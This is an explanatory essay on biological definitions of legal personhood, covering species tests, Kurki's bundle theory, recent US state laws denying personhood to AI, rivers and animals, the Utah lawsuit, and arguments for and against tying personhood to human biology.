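# Biological definitions of legal personhood and the cases that test them

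## What is a legal person, and what makes a definition biological?

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings, companies, cities and states are all legal persons. Several American states, including Utah and Tennessee, have passed or proposed laws that reserve legal personhood for human beings or explicitly deny it to things such as artificial intelligence. These laws connect a legal idea, personhood, to a biological one, membership of a species. Both ideas are clear enough in daily life, but both have borderline cases that are hard to decide.

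Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are not. A newborn baby and a newly registered company can each own a house, be party to a contract and sue, although a guardian has to sign for the baby and a director for the company. The baby is a legal person from birth without anyone applying, whereas the company becomes one only because its founders followed a procedure laid down in a statute. Their rights also differ. For instance, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects the personal data of natural persons, so it covers the baby but not the company.

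Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2023) stress in *The legal personhood of human brain organoids* that the conditions for natural and juridical personhood have little in common. An entity that cannot be a natural person may still qualify as a juridical one, which they think earlier writers on cultured human brain tissue had overlooked.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, sides with the view that a natural person's legal status is as much a product of law as a company's, though the word "natural" can suggest otherwise. Legal systems have withheld part or all of that status from slaves, married women and prisoners. Human rights law now guarantees it to everyone born, but that guarantee is itself law. Kurki cites the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who treated "human being" as a concept of biology and "person" as a concept of jurisprudence. A legislature that defines persons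 by species is choosing to link the two concepts, and it could have defined persons differently.

Moral status is also distinct from legal personhood. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. A dog has moral status if there is a reason not to hurt it that concerns the dog itself and not only its owner's feelings, yet no typical Western legal system makes it a legal person. A company is a legal person, but few people think that dissolving one wrongs the company as opposed to its staff or creditors. Legal protection does not prove moral status either. A city may forbid anyone to damage a painting, but according to *Moral Status*, a philosophical study, a painting lacks moral status because it has no interests, and any duty to preserve it is owed for somebody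 else's sake.

### Personhood as a bundle

On the simplest account of legal personhood, whatever holds a right or a duty is a legal person, and everything else is a thing. Kurki (2019), in *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, calls this the Orthodox View and argues that it conflicts with what nearly all lawyers believe about who is a person. On one theory of rights, someone holds a right when another's duty serves their interests. Animal welfare statutes impose duties that serve animals' interests, so animals would hold rights and already be legal persons. By the same reasoning, as his earlier chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* points out, foetuses would be persons wherever the law forbids certain abortions. On the rival theory, someone holds a right when they have the power to enforce or waive another's duty. This excludes animals and foetuses, but also newborn babies.

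Requiring a legal person to have both rights and duties does not help define the term, because babies are legal persons but cannot bear duties. A New York court applied this requirement in 2014, when it refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons because they cannot bear legal responsibilities.

Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents", much as property lawyers treat ownership. An entity can hold some incidents and lack others. He divides them into passive incidents, which require no action by the holder, and active ones. The passive incidents are protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, immunity from being anyone's property, standing in court, and recognition as the victim of a crime. The active incidents are the power to manage one's own affairs, for example by making contracts, and responsibility for what one does. A newborn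 has all the passive incidents and none of the active ones. If the baby inherits a flat, a guardian must manage it and deal with the tax for the baby's benefit.

People acquire the active incidents of legal personhood piecemeal. Kurki's example is Finland's law on religious membership. Until a child is twelve, the adults with custody decide. From twelve the child can block a change, from fifteen the child can join or leave a religious community with the adults' written consent, and an adult decides alone. It would be hard to say at which of these ages the child becomes a legal person. The legal status of slaves in the American South before the Civil War was also patchy, in a much uglier way. They could not make enforceable contracts, but criminal courts could convict them, and they could appeal.

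Kurki concedes that the theory is complicated and that the border it draws is blurred. Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar who reviewed the 2019 book, thinks the complication is unnecessary. In *Shaving Ockham*, he prefers to define a legal person simply as a holder of fundamental rights, meaning strong protections that other people's interests cannot easily override and that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. Like Kurki's theory, this definition counts babies and companies as legal persons, but not animals and slaves. The two disagree mainly about where to apply the label "person", since Fasel accepts that legal personhood comes in different forms.

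Because the parts of legal personhood are separable, a law that only declares that an entity "is not a person" does not settle whether a trustee can hold money for its benefit, whether its owner may destroy it, or who pays if it causes harm. The same separability applies to artificial intelligence. In the 2019 book's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki argues that only an AI of "ultimate value", one that matters for its own sake, could have the purely passive status of an infant. An AI without such value might still hold certain rights as the administrator of a project that humans had defined.

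### What "member of the species Homo sapiens" requires

A biological definition makes personhood depend on being a living member of the human species. It usually relies on a species test, which defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Under the *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002*, which remains in the U.S. Code, the words "person" and "human being" in any federal statute include "every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". Because the Act uses the word "include", it covers newborns without excluding anything else. A law that used "means" or "only" would also exclude everything outside the definition.

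To satisfy a species test, an entity must be an organism, be alive, and belong to the species.

The members of a species are whole organisms, so a kidney on ice is living human tissue but not a human being. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Biological Individuals* describes an organism, as a first approximation, as a well-integrated thing with its own metabolism that functions as a whole. Biologists have not agreed on a more precise definition. The entry cites the historians Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart, who found 23 criteria for an individual or an organism in two centuries of writing. The most common was causal integration among the parts. The disputes mostly concern creatures very unlike humans, such as a fungus in Michigan that weighs more than ten tons and may or may not be a single organism. Ordinary human bodies meet almost any of the criteria, so the requirement that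 a human being be an organism attracts little notice.

American patent law already depends on a distinction between human organisms and human material. In 2011 Congress barred patents on any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's guidance for examiners, *Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019), quotes Dave Weldon, the congressman behind the wording. He said the ban would not affect patents on genes, stem cells and animals with human genes, which the office had already granted, but would cover claims to human organisms, including embryos and foetuses. Congress never defined "human organism", as Amanda Russo noted in a New York University law journal.

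Many countries recognise a person as dead when either the heart or the brain irreversibly stops working. Kataoka and colleagues point out that the brain criterion concerns only the neural activity that integrates the body as a whole. "Alive" in a species test therefore describes the organism, not its cells, many of which go on living for hours after the person has died.

### How biologists decide membership

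Biologists disagree most about the last requirement, though it sounds the most scientific. There are more than twenty definitions of "species" in the professional literature, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Species*. A list of human features doesn't solve the problem, because evolution makes it unlikely that any trait is shared by all members of a species and no other creature. A mutation can remove a trait from one descendant, and related species inherit many of the same traits. For example, someone born without the capacity for speech or reason is still human.

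Descent is the most widely used answer. On this approach, a species is a lineage, a branch of the tree of life, and an organism belongs to it by having the right ancestors. The encyclopedia compares it to a family, in which a neighbour's boy who looks exactly like your son is still not your son. The test is easy to apply to ordinary people because they all have human parents. But lineages separate gradually, so there was no first human being whose parents belonged to another species. The test also assumes that an organism comes from one lineage. An organism grown from the cells of two species has ancestors in both, so by this test it belongs to both.

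Other biologists define a species as a group whose members can mate and produce fertile offspring, as human populations everywhere do. The definition applies to populations; applied to individuals, it would wrongly exclude children and everyone who is infertile. It is therefore a poor guide to classifying a single unusual organism with no population of its own. It can also fail to separate populations clearly. In a "ring species", each population in a chain can breed with its neighbours, but those at the far ends cannot breed with each other.

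Another biological test is similarity, now usually measured in DNA. A laboratory would probably use this test, and any two people are so alike genetically that it gives a quick and reliable answer for them. But similarity comes in degrees, and nothing in biology fixes the percentage at which a genome stops being human. The test also cannot show whether a sample came from a person or a dish, because a cultured skin cell carries the same genome as its donor. Taxonomists generally do not define species by similarity. On the lineage view, a creature on a distant planet with a human genome but no human ancestor would not be human.

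The philosopher Michael Devitt finds the reliance on ancestry and breeding unsatisfying. Saying that someone is human because they descend from humans, or can breed with them, doesn't explain why those other people are human, and Devitt thinks the answer must eventually lie inside the organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that internal mechanisms vary within a species and can change over time, while an organism cannot leave its lineage and stay in the species. That seems the better argument, and it gives a drafter something usable. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz goes further, arguing that all the rival definitions agree that species are separately evolving lineages, with interbreeding and the other criteria serving as evidence. A court could adopt this position by making descent the test and accepting DNA as proof of it. The position is contested, though, because biologists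 need those other criteria to say where one lineage ends and the next begins. A statute that says only "member of the species Homo sapiens" does not choose among these approaches, which goes unnoticed as long as they all agree.

### Species and substrate

A species test depends on whether an entity belongs to *Homo sapiens*, while a substrate test depends on what the entity is made of, such as living cells. A chimpanzee is made of living cells but fails the species test. A woman with a titanium hip passes the species test but would fail a stricter substrate test that required persons to be made entirely of living tissue. People sometimes describe a species test as a rule that persons must be made of flesh and not silicon, probably because a laptop fails both kinds of test. The two can give different results for entities that mix materials or that consist of human cells without being human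 organisms.

### Testing the wording

Fair criticism of such a law starts from its exact words, since a paraphrase like "only humans can be persons" tends to remove the defects of the original. The critic then applies each requirement to one particular entity to see whether it falls inside the definition, outside it or neither. The rule's purpose matters only after that. The rule is over-inclusive if its words cover something it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive if they miss something it was meant to cover. If the words support both including and excluding the entity, the result is undetermined, and the entity is a boundary entity for that definition.

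Three invented rules show how a biological definition can go wrong. "A person is anything that contains living human cells" is over-inclusive because it makes a biopsy sample a person. "Only a living member of the species Homo sapiens is a legal person" is under-inclusive because it excludes companies, unless the legislature meant to end their legal personhood. "Every member of the species Homo sapiens is a person" is undetermined for a Neanderthal, if one were ever brought back. Neanderthals had children with the ancestors of people now living, and scientists still disagree over whether they were a separate species.

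The same rule can be over-inclusive for one purpose and exact for another, so any claim about the purpose needs evidence too, from the rest of the statute, its preamble or what its sponsors said in debate. A rule that precisely carries out a bad purpose still passes this test, because whether the purpose was good is a separate question.

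## What do the laws that reserve personhood for humans say?

The enacted statutes are short. Idaho's has two sentences, Utah's fits on a page, and Tennessee's changes the meaning of one word. Lawmakers have used three kinds of wording: the species test; the exclusion list, which names the things that cannot be persons; and, in bills in Ohio and Missouri, a declaration that artificial intelligence is non-sentient. Some texts combine two.

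| State and bill | Form | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Exclusion list | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota, HB 1361 | Exclusion list within a definition of "person" | In force since April 2023 |
| Utah, HB 249 | Exclusion list with a species test | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee, SB 837 | Exclusion list within a definition of "person" | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Exclusion list | Awaiting a floor vote in April 2026; no enactment on record |
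| Missouri, HB 2286 | Utah's list, reworded | Filed |
| Missouri, HBs 1746 and 1769 | Declaration of non-sentience | At least as far as a House committee's rewritten text |
| Ohio, HB 469 | Declaration of non-sentience | Three committee hearings, the last in November 2025 |

After residents of Orange County tried to secure legal rights for two rivers, Florida passed a related law in 2020 that bars local governments from recognising rights in plants, animals or bodies of water. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the fullest study of these laws, leaves Florida out because its law only reserves the decision to the state. Liebman, a law professor who runs an animal-justice programme, opposes the Idaho and Utah laws, but he bases his account of how they passed on recordings of the hearings.

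### The species test

Congress put a species test into federal law in 2002, two decades before Utah passed its own. Courts use definitions at the start of the U.S. Code to interpret ordinary words in federal statutes. Under section 1 of Title 1, "person" includes companies, associations and partnerships as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. Section 8, the 2002 provision, adds any human infant that is born alive, however early in its development the birth comes, and identifies human infants by their membership of *Homo sapiens*. An infant counts as born alive if, once fully outside the mother, it breathes, has a heartbeat or a pulsing umbilical cord, or moves its voluntary muscles. Section 8 neither affirms nor denies the legal status of a member of the species before that point. Both sections use the word "include", so neither excludes a river or a robot.

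The Utah Code defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens". It forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals or "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". The ban applies to courts, local councils, agencies with rule-making power and the Legislature.

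The bill's definition of a human being has less effect than it seems to. The operative text uses the phrase "human being" only once, in the eleventh item, and no clause makes a human being a person, although Walt Brooks, the Republican state representative who sponsored the bill, told a Senate committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". Each item applies on its own, so an entity that belongs to *Homo sapiens* falls outside the eleventh but would still be covered if it fell under any of the other ten. The words "classified as" also leave membership of the species to taxonomists, without choosing among the rival tests of ancestry, interbreeding and similarity. The bill defines "body of water" more carefully, settling whether the water has to be moving, but it does not define artificial intelligence or "inanimate object".

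It is harder to work out what the ban forbids. Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", or those of a person other than an individual. That could mean any of those rights or all of them, and Liebman argues that both readings cause trouble. Utah already punishes the unjustified killing of an animal and allows people to set up trusts for their pets, so animals there have something like a right to life and an interest in property. If one right is enough to make a person, the ban contradicts those statutes. If personhood requires all of them, the ban stops almost nothing, because many undoubted legal persons also lack some. Utah children under five, for example, cannot be liable for negligence. If personhood instead requires some sufficient number of rights, a judge has no way to count them.

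Liebman takes this as evidence that "personhood" has no stable legal meaning. The debates suggest a more workable reading, in which the law bars the general status of personhood but leaves particular protections alone. Senator Michael Kennedy said the Legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to function without making it a person, and Brooks told the House that it had enhanced the rights of lakes and streams in the past. This seems the better reading, though the ban's opening words, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", count against it.

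### Members of a taxonomic domain

Utah's eleventh item is oddly drafted because it uses the word "domain", the broadest rank in biological classification. Most textbooks recognise three domains: bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but differ from them chemically) and eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus. Humans are eukaryotes, and so are cows, oak trees and mushrooms, so the item depends entirely on the words "that is not a human being" to separate people from animals and plants.

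Those words could describe either "member" or "domain". If they describe "member", the item covers every organism that is not human, which is surely what the Legislature meant. Plants and nonhuman animals have their own items, so this one adds fungi, bacteria and other microbes. If the words describe "domain", the item absurdly covers every living thing, including people, because no domain is a human being. A court might instead read "domain that is not a human being" as a domain that contains no humans, but then the item would cover bacteria and not mushrooms, which share a domain with humans. Under any reading, the item may exclude viruses, because virologists sort them into "realms" rather than domains.

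These flaws have caused no problems so far, because nobody is likely to ask a Utah court to recognise a virus or a mushroom as a person. But the species test appears only in the catch-all, so any unusual organism that is not plainly a plant or an animal would be judged under that clause.

Missouri's House Bill 2286 copies Utah's list but changes this wording. According to the bill's official summary, the last item covers "any member of a taxonomic species that is not a human being". This is better because species is the rank that separates humans from everything else, and both ways of parsing the sentence now give the same result. But it also creates a gap that Utah's version doesn't have. Every organism belongs to some domain, but one bred or built from two species may not belong to any recognised species, and Missouri's last item would then not apply to it.

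### The exclusion lists

Idaho passed the first of the state bans. Tammy Nichols, then a Republican representative, introduced it in February 2022 as Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022), which barred personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Human beings are animals, so read literally, the bill denied them personhood too. It also had no savings clause to protect existing legal persons such as companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. On 1 March, Nichols brought the committee a substitute that inserted "nonhuman" before "animals" and protected companies and cities. The House passed the substitute 50 to 17 and the Senate passed it 30 to 5.

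Idaho's version, *Personhood Status* (2022), does not define personhood or anything on the list. The Legislature placed it among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, which suggests that legislators were mainly worried about a river or an animal suing.

North Dakota's bill was originally much broader. An early draft before the Legislative Assembly declared an individual's rights superior to those of environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations and governmental entities, and barred all of these from personhood "or any right personhood entails". A separate clause protected existing legal persons, but the draft would apparently have stopped any new company from becoming a legal person.

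Legislators replaced all of this with a definition. Under North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" means an individual, an organisation or a government body, and does not include "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The final text still has the error that Idaho caught, since it excludes animals and an individual is an animal. The error is harmless in practice because the definition lists individuals first. The House gave the bill final approval by 85 votes to 5, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023), and the governor signed it in April 2023.

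A definition like North Dakota's has a narrower effect than a ban like Utah's. It settles what "person" means in state statutes. It does not address rights that a statute grants to an animal or a lake by name, and it does not govern claims under the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. Utah's ban also applies to judges deciding those claims.

Tennessee's law has the most misleading history of the group. Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as filed in February 2025, contained a true species test. It defined a natural person as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", and defined a human being in the same words but added the unborn "from fertilization to full gestation". Its definition of life followed a common dictionary entry but left out the reference to plants, so that life became the condition that "distinguishes animals from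 inorganic matter". The bill also excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person", "natural person" and "life".

Those definitions would have been in the part of the Tennessee code that governs how to read the rest of it. A definition of "human being" that begins at fertilisation would therefore have applied to every other Tennessee statute that uses the phrase, unless the context required otherwise. A general definition of "life" fits badly in the code because the word also appears there in phrases such as "life insurance".

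On 6 April 2026 the Senate adopted an amendment that removed all three definitions. According to Legilist's *SB 837*, the rewritten bill only clarified that "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The House took up the Senate's bill two days later, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The enacted law's official caption, as reproduced by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, matches the amendment. Other pages are out of date, such as AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026), which describes the law by its filed text, with definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" that Tennessee did not enact.

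Tennessee's law is a short list of exclusions aimed at machines. It does not define persons by species, although people often cite it as though it did, and unlike the lists in Idaho, Utah and North Dakota, it does not exclude animals or rivers. The amendment probably changed little for AI, because an AI that cannot be a person cannot be a natural person either.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 closely follows Idaho's model. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, it would bar personhood for AI systems, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects from 1 November 2026. The latest action listed in Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) is the bill's placement on general order, the list of bills ready for floor debate, on 21 April. The legislature has to adjourn by the end of May, so the bill has lapsed unless it passed before then.

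### Declaring AI non-sentient

The Ohio and Missouri bills do not mention species. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It would bar AI systems from being legal persons and bar the law from treating them as conscious, self-aware, or having other "traits of living beings". The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, which merges two bills, uses nearly the same words.

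Such a declaration is more a rule about evidence than a finding about machines. A court that had to treat AI systems as non-sentient could not hear expert testimony that one of them was sentient, however good the testimony. The declaration is also unnecessary for denying personhood, since the next clause denies it outright. It seems designed to remove the most likely argument for changing the rule later. The phrase "traits of living beings" assumes that consciousness belongs to living things, though neither bill defines life.

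In other respects these two bills are the most careful of the group. The Idaho and Tennessee laws leave open which particular rights and duties a non-person might still have. On Kurki's account of personhood as a bundle of separable incidents, this is a large gap, and the Ohio bill fills much of it. Under the bill, an AI system could not marry, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment would be void. Whatever the system generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The system could not be liable for anything. The owner or user who directed it would be liable for harm, and the developer or manufacturer would be liable for defects.

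The two bills differ on liability. Missouri's would excuse developers and deployers from punitive damages and criminal wrongdoing in negligence cases if they had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risk. Ohio's has no such exemption, but it protects parent companies. Someone harmed by a subsidiary's AI could hold the parent liable only by showing, for instance, that the parent had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary or used the corporate structure to hide who was liable.

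The bills also define AI differently. Missouri's uses the definition in federal law. Ohio's covers any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which is broad enough to raise questions about people with brain implants. Both bills define "emergent properties" but never use the term, which suggests that they share a template. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the Ohio legislature's research office, notes the unused definition in the Ohio bill.

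The Ohio House of Representatives' official committee record for *House Bill 469* lists hearings in October and November 2025 but no vote. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified in favour. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of December 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session closes.

### What happens to companies

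Taken literally, a rule that only humans can be persons would abolish the legal personality of every business in the state. None of these legislatures intended that, and they dealt with the problem in different ways.

North Dakota's definition of "person" includes organisations. Tennessee's filed bill listed "a corporation, firm, company, or association" under "person" before it excluded machines. The amendment's summary describes only the exclusion, which leaves companies' legal status unchanged. A statement from Tennessee House Republicans confirms that the sponsors meant companies to remain persons for certain purposes. Ohio and Missouri define "person" to include any entity that already has legal personhood under state law, except AI systems.

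Idaho and Oklahoma use savings clauses. Idaho's ban does not revoke the status of any city, company or other entity "recognized by the laws of the state of Idaho as such" before 1 July 2022. The date may apply to each company or to each kind of company. On the first reading, the clause does not protect a bakery that incorporated in 2024. The second reading is far more sensible, but it still does not cover any new type of business entity that Idaho may create. Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, raises a different problem. Some companies already run largely on AI, and Idaho law recognises these companies but not the systems that make their decisions.

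Utah's ban does not mention companies, so whether it applies to them depends on whether a company is an "inanimate object". The law's definition of legal personhood refers to persons "other than an individual", so the Legislature evidently expected some such persons to go on existing, and another Utah statute counts corporations as persons. Still, the bill's supporters did not clarify the matter. Kennedy wrongly told a committee that corporations had not received personhood. Brooks would not answer when a journalist asked whether companies should lose theirs, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, filed against the law.

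The Utah Attorney General's Office gave a clearer answer in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), which describes personhood as reserved for humans and for entities that "both the legislature and common law" explicitly recognise. "Both" must be a slip, because limited liability companies exist only by statute and would fail that test. If the word is read as "either", every Utah company keeps its personhood. A sentence in the law saying so would have settled the point.

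### What the sponsors wanted

In Idaho and Utah the laws were aimed mainly at the rights-of-nature movement, which seeks legal standing for rivers, lakes and forests. Nichols told Idaho's House committee that groups were using personhood to keep natural resources "from being utilized", and later said that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue. She conceded that no such effort existed in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". Brooks cited a river in Brazil and Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo whose release the Nonhuman Rights Project had sought through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Utah already had a campaign for the personhood of the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Six residents spoke against the Utah bill at its first hearing, and one cited a state survey in which 60% of respondents supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake.

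Some of the sponsors' evidence was wrong. Nichols told her colleagues that an orangutan had brought its personhood from Argentina to Florida, and that a planned robot brothel in Texas was about to give its machines workers' rights. Liebman found that an Argentine appeal court had vacated the orangutan's personhood ruling, and that nobody in the Texas dispute appears to have proposed rights for the robots. He describes this as a moral panic, which is fair to these examples but less fair to the practical worry Representative Norm Thurston raised in Utah, that giving animals the rights of a person would create "a whole morass of problems", such as who would act as guardian. Support for the laws followed party lines. Across the two states, Liebman counts 162 Republicans in favour and 5 against, and 3 Democrats in favour and 34 against.

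Liability matters more to the sponsors of the newer bills. Representative Cody Maynard said Oklahoma's bill would stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws", as quoted in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). But the bill's published summary does not assign responsibility for harm. Denying personhood does stop a company from escaping liability by blaming an AI system that is legally separate from it, but only the Ohio and Missouri bills specify who pays instead. The Tennessee sponsors pointed to AI candidates on ballots, AI chief executives and suicides linked to chatbot companions. A definition of "person" could affect AI candidates and chief executives where the rules require a person, but it has no bearing on the suicides.

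The last aim is to protect the special standing of human beings. Senator Mark Pody of Tennessee wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Maynard said that rights come from the Creator, and is quoted in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". In North Dakota, Thomsen (2023), in *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361*, argued on behalf of a family-policy group that the rights in the state constitution belong to "a living biological person". This aim best fits a species test, but the enacted texts serve it least directly, since none of the four state laws defines a person by species.

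### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project and Joel Ban, a Utah lawyer, sued the state in January 2025. They read the law as a ban on recognising any right in anything that is not human, because in their view any entity with a single legal right is a legal person. They argued that the law violated the Utah constitution's separation of powers by taking away the courts' power to develop the common law and by binding future legislatures. They also argued that it cancelled the right to enforce pet trusts, which violated the constitution's guarantee of access to the courts.

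The state replied that the law took away no existing rights and that a later legislature could amend or repeal it like any other statute. The second point is plainly right, so Utah's ban on the Legislature itself has little force. The state also argued that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The plaintiffs had relied on a Utah rule that let a suitable party sue over matters of great public importance without having been personally harmed. The Legislature had just passed a bill that would abolish that rule on 7 May 2025.

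On 8 May the trial court dismissed the case as non-justiciable, meaning unsuitable for a court to decide, and Liebman's 2026 account of the litigation ends with that order. The law remains in force, and the court did not decide whether it is constitutional. In its motion, the state said that a pet owner's relatives might be able to bring a stronger case if they were disputing a will that left the estate to a trust for the pet.

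## Why tie personhood to human biology, and why not?

The Utah lawsuit ended before any court had weighed the reasons for tying legal personhood to human biology. People who defend that tie usually want the law to say both that every human being is a legal person and that no animal, river or machine can become one. A legislature can adopt the first rule without the second, as Congress did in its born-alive definition, and an argument for one rule often doesn't support the other.

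### Equality among human beings

The equality argument for tying personhood to species has two premises. The first is that a newborn baby and an adult with a severe cognitive disability matter as much as anyone else, which most people believe. The second is that no test of ability is consistent with this belief. If personhood required self-consciousness or moral responsibility, infants and some disabled adults would not qualify. A lower threshold, such as the capacity to feel pain, would admit most of them along with a great many animals, and it would probably still exclude babies with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain. Species membership includes all these people and does not come in degrees, so on this argument the law should define personhood by species.

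The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains a further problem with ability tests. Mental abilities come in degrees, but these tests give everyone above a threshold the same status. A supporter has to say why a small difference in ability at the threshold affects status when a large difference above it does not. Using potential instead of ability doesn't help much, because some human beings never had the potential for rational thought in any sense that would set them apart from animals.

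People who base personhood on species often appeal to the nature of the kind. The legal philosopher John Finnis holds that a person is anyone who belongs to a kind of being with a rational nature, whether or not that individual can reason. McMahan (2005) objects in *Our Fellow Creatures* that a trait typical of a group does not become part of a member who lacks it. He imagines that all human beings come into existence with an inherently sinful nature and deserve hell, except for one woman whom God created without it. A just God would judge her by what she is, not by what human beings are normally like. McMahan suspects that judging individuals by their kind appeals to people because they usually see it used to raise someone's status.

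Thomas Scanlon, another philosopher, also relies on a "tie of birth": being born to human parents gives other humans a reason to treat someone as one of them. McMahan replies that sharing a species is a bare biological relation, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. He adds that the tie would give a Martian no such reason. That objection matters little for law, which humans write and apply, but the comparison with race is serious. A legislature could answer that it only needs a rule that covers every human being, which a rule based on species does, and that it needs no theory of why species matters.

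Even so, the argument shows only that being human is enough for personhood. A law that made every member of *Homo sapiens* a person, and allowed that some other beings might be persons too, would protect a disabled child just as well. Ehrett (2026) tries to close this gap in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a policy brief for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. He argues that the case for AI personhood often rests on cognitive benchmarks, so accepting it would teach people that personhood depends on intelligence, which would harm disabled people. This is a prediction about attitudes, and it applies only to laws that admit AI because of its intelligence. Companies were made legal persons for convenience, and this does not seem to have lowered the standing of infants.

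### Certainty

Courts need to know quickly who can sue, inherit or be the victim of a murder. A species test makes the answer obvious in practically every case, whereas a test of consciousness would bring rival experts into court. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) argues that no measurement could settle whether an AI system is conscious, because someone always has to interpret the result.

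The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives this argument a moral basis by proposing an "irrebuttable" presumption, one that no evidence can overturn, that every human being has full moral status. Cognitive potential is hard to assess, observers tend to underestimate disabled people, and a wrongful denial is terrible for its victim. The entry acknowledges the objection that this makes equality depend on tests being unreliable, so perfect tests would allow us to start excluding people. It replies that the presumption also does some good. Relatives and carers report that people who first seemed unable to respond revealed wishes and moods over time, and treating them as members of the community seems to help them become members.

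None of this supports a ban on nonhuman persons. The presumption accepts some mistaken inclusions in order to avoid mistaken exclusions, and a ban does the opposite. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, is broadly sympathetic to full personhood for all human beings from birth until consciousness permanently ends, and then considers AI systems whose personhood is "debatable", meaning that reasonable people could take either side. Both mistakes could be grave here, since granting such a system full rights could mean sacrificing people for a thing with no interests, and refusing could mean wronging a person. A bright-line rule avoids the argument in court but does not lower either risk. The line also doesn't have to be drawn at species, since a rule that excludes all software is just as easy to apply.

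### Accountability

If an AI system were a legal person, a victim might have to sue the system instead of the firm that built it. The system would have no money unless someone gave it some, and it is unclear what would count as punishing it. The firm would escape liability, so the law should keep treating software as a thing. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) likewise warn in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that robot rights could shield companies from accountability. Ehrett adds that it would be hard even to identify the defendant, because a chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres.

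AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary on the American bills, argues instead that personhood could help deter harm by AI. An agent acting on its own may cause harm that no human intended or carelessly allowed, so a negligence claim against the company could fail. If the agent could own property, a court could take its money or bar it from using computing power. An agent with goals would have a reason to avoid these penalties even if it felt nothing. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for property and contract rights for advanced AI for similar reasons.

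The best reply is that a legislature can impose strict liability, which makes the owner pay whether or not anyone was at fault. AI Frontiers accepts that existing solutions of this kind can handle today's language models. Making the owner pay also seems simpler than giving software a bank account, and it keeps the incentive to prevent harm with people who can change the product.

A ban on AI personhood does not guarantee accountability either. When the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source. The judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Ehrett thinks the trend in case law may still favour this defence, because a company is already a legal person and can present the output as its own. None of the state bans would prevent this.

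The worry about accountability supports a liability rule or, at most, excluding AI systems from personhood. It is not a reason to limit personhood by species, since making a chimpanzee a legal person would not help a software company avoid liability.

### Human dignity

Some sponsors also give a religious reason. Claggett, the Ohio bill's sponsor, has invoked *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made only human beings in his image. On this view, God gives people their worth, so they have it whatever their abilities or disabilities. Ehrett argues that the American founders held a related idea, that people have a right to speak freely because God made them speaking creatures by nature. On this account, a government that violates the right does not have the power to revoke it.

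This tradition gave institutions a lesser standing. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) write in *The Rights Monster* that Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on church law allowed monasteries certain rights, but of a different kind from a human being's, because a monastery has no soul.

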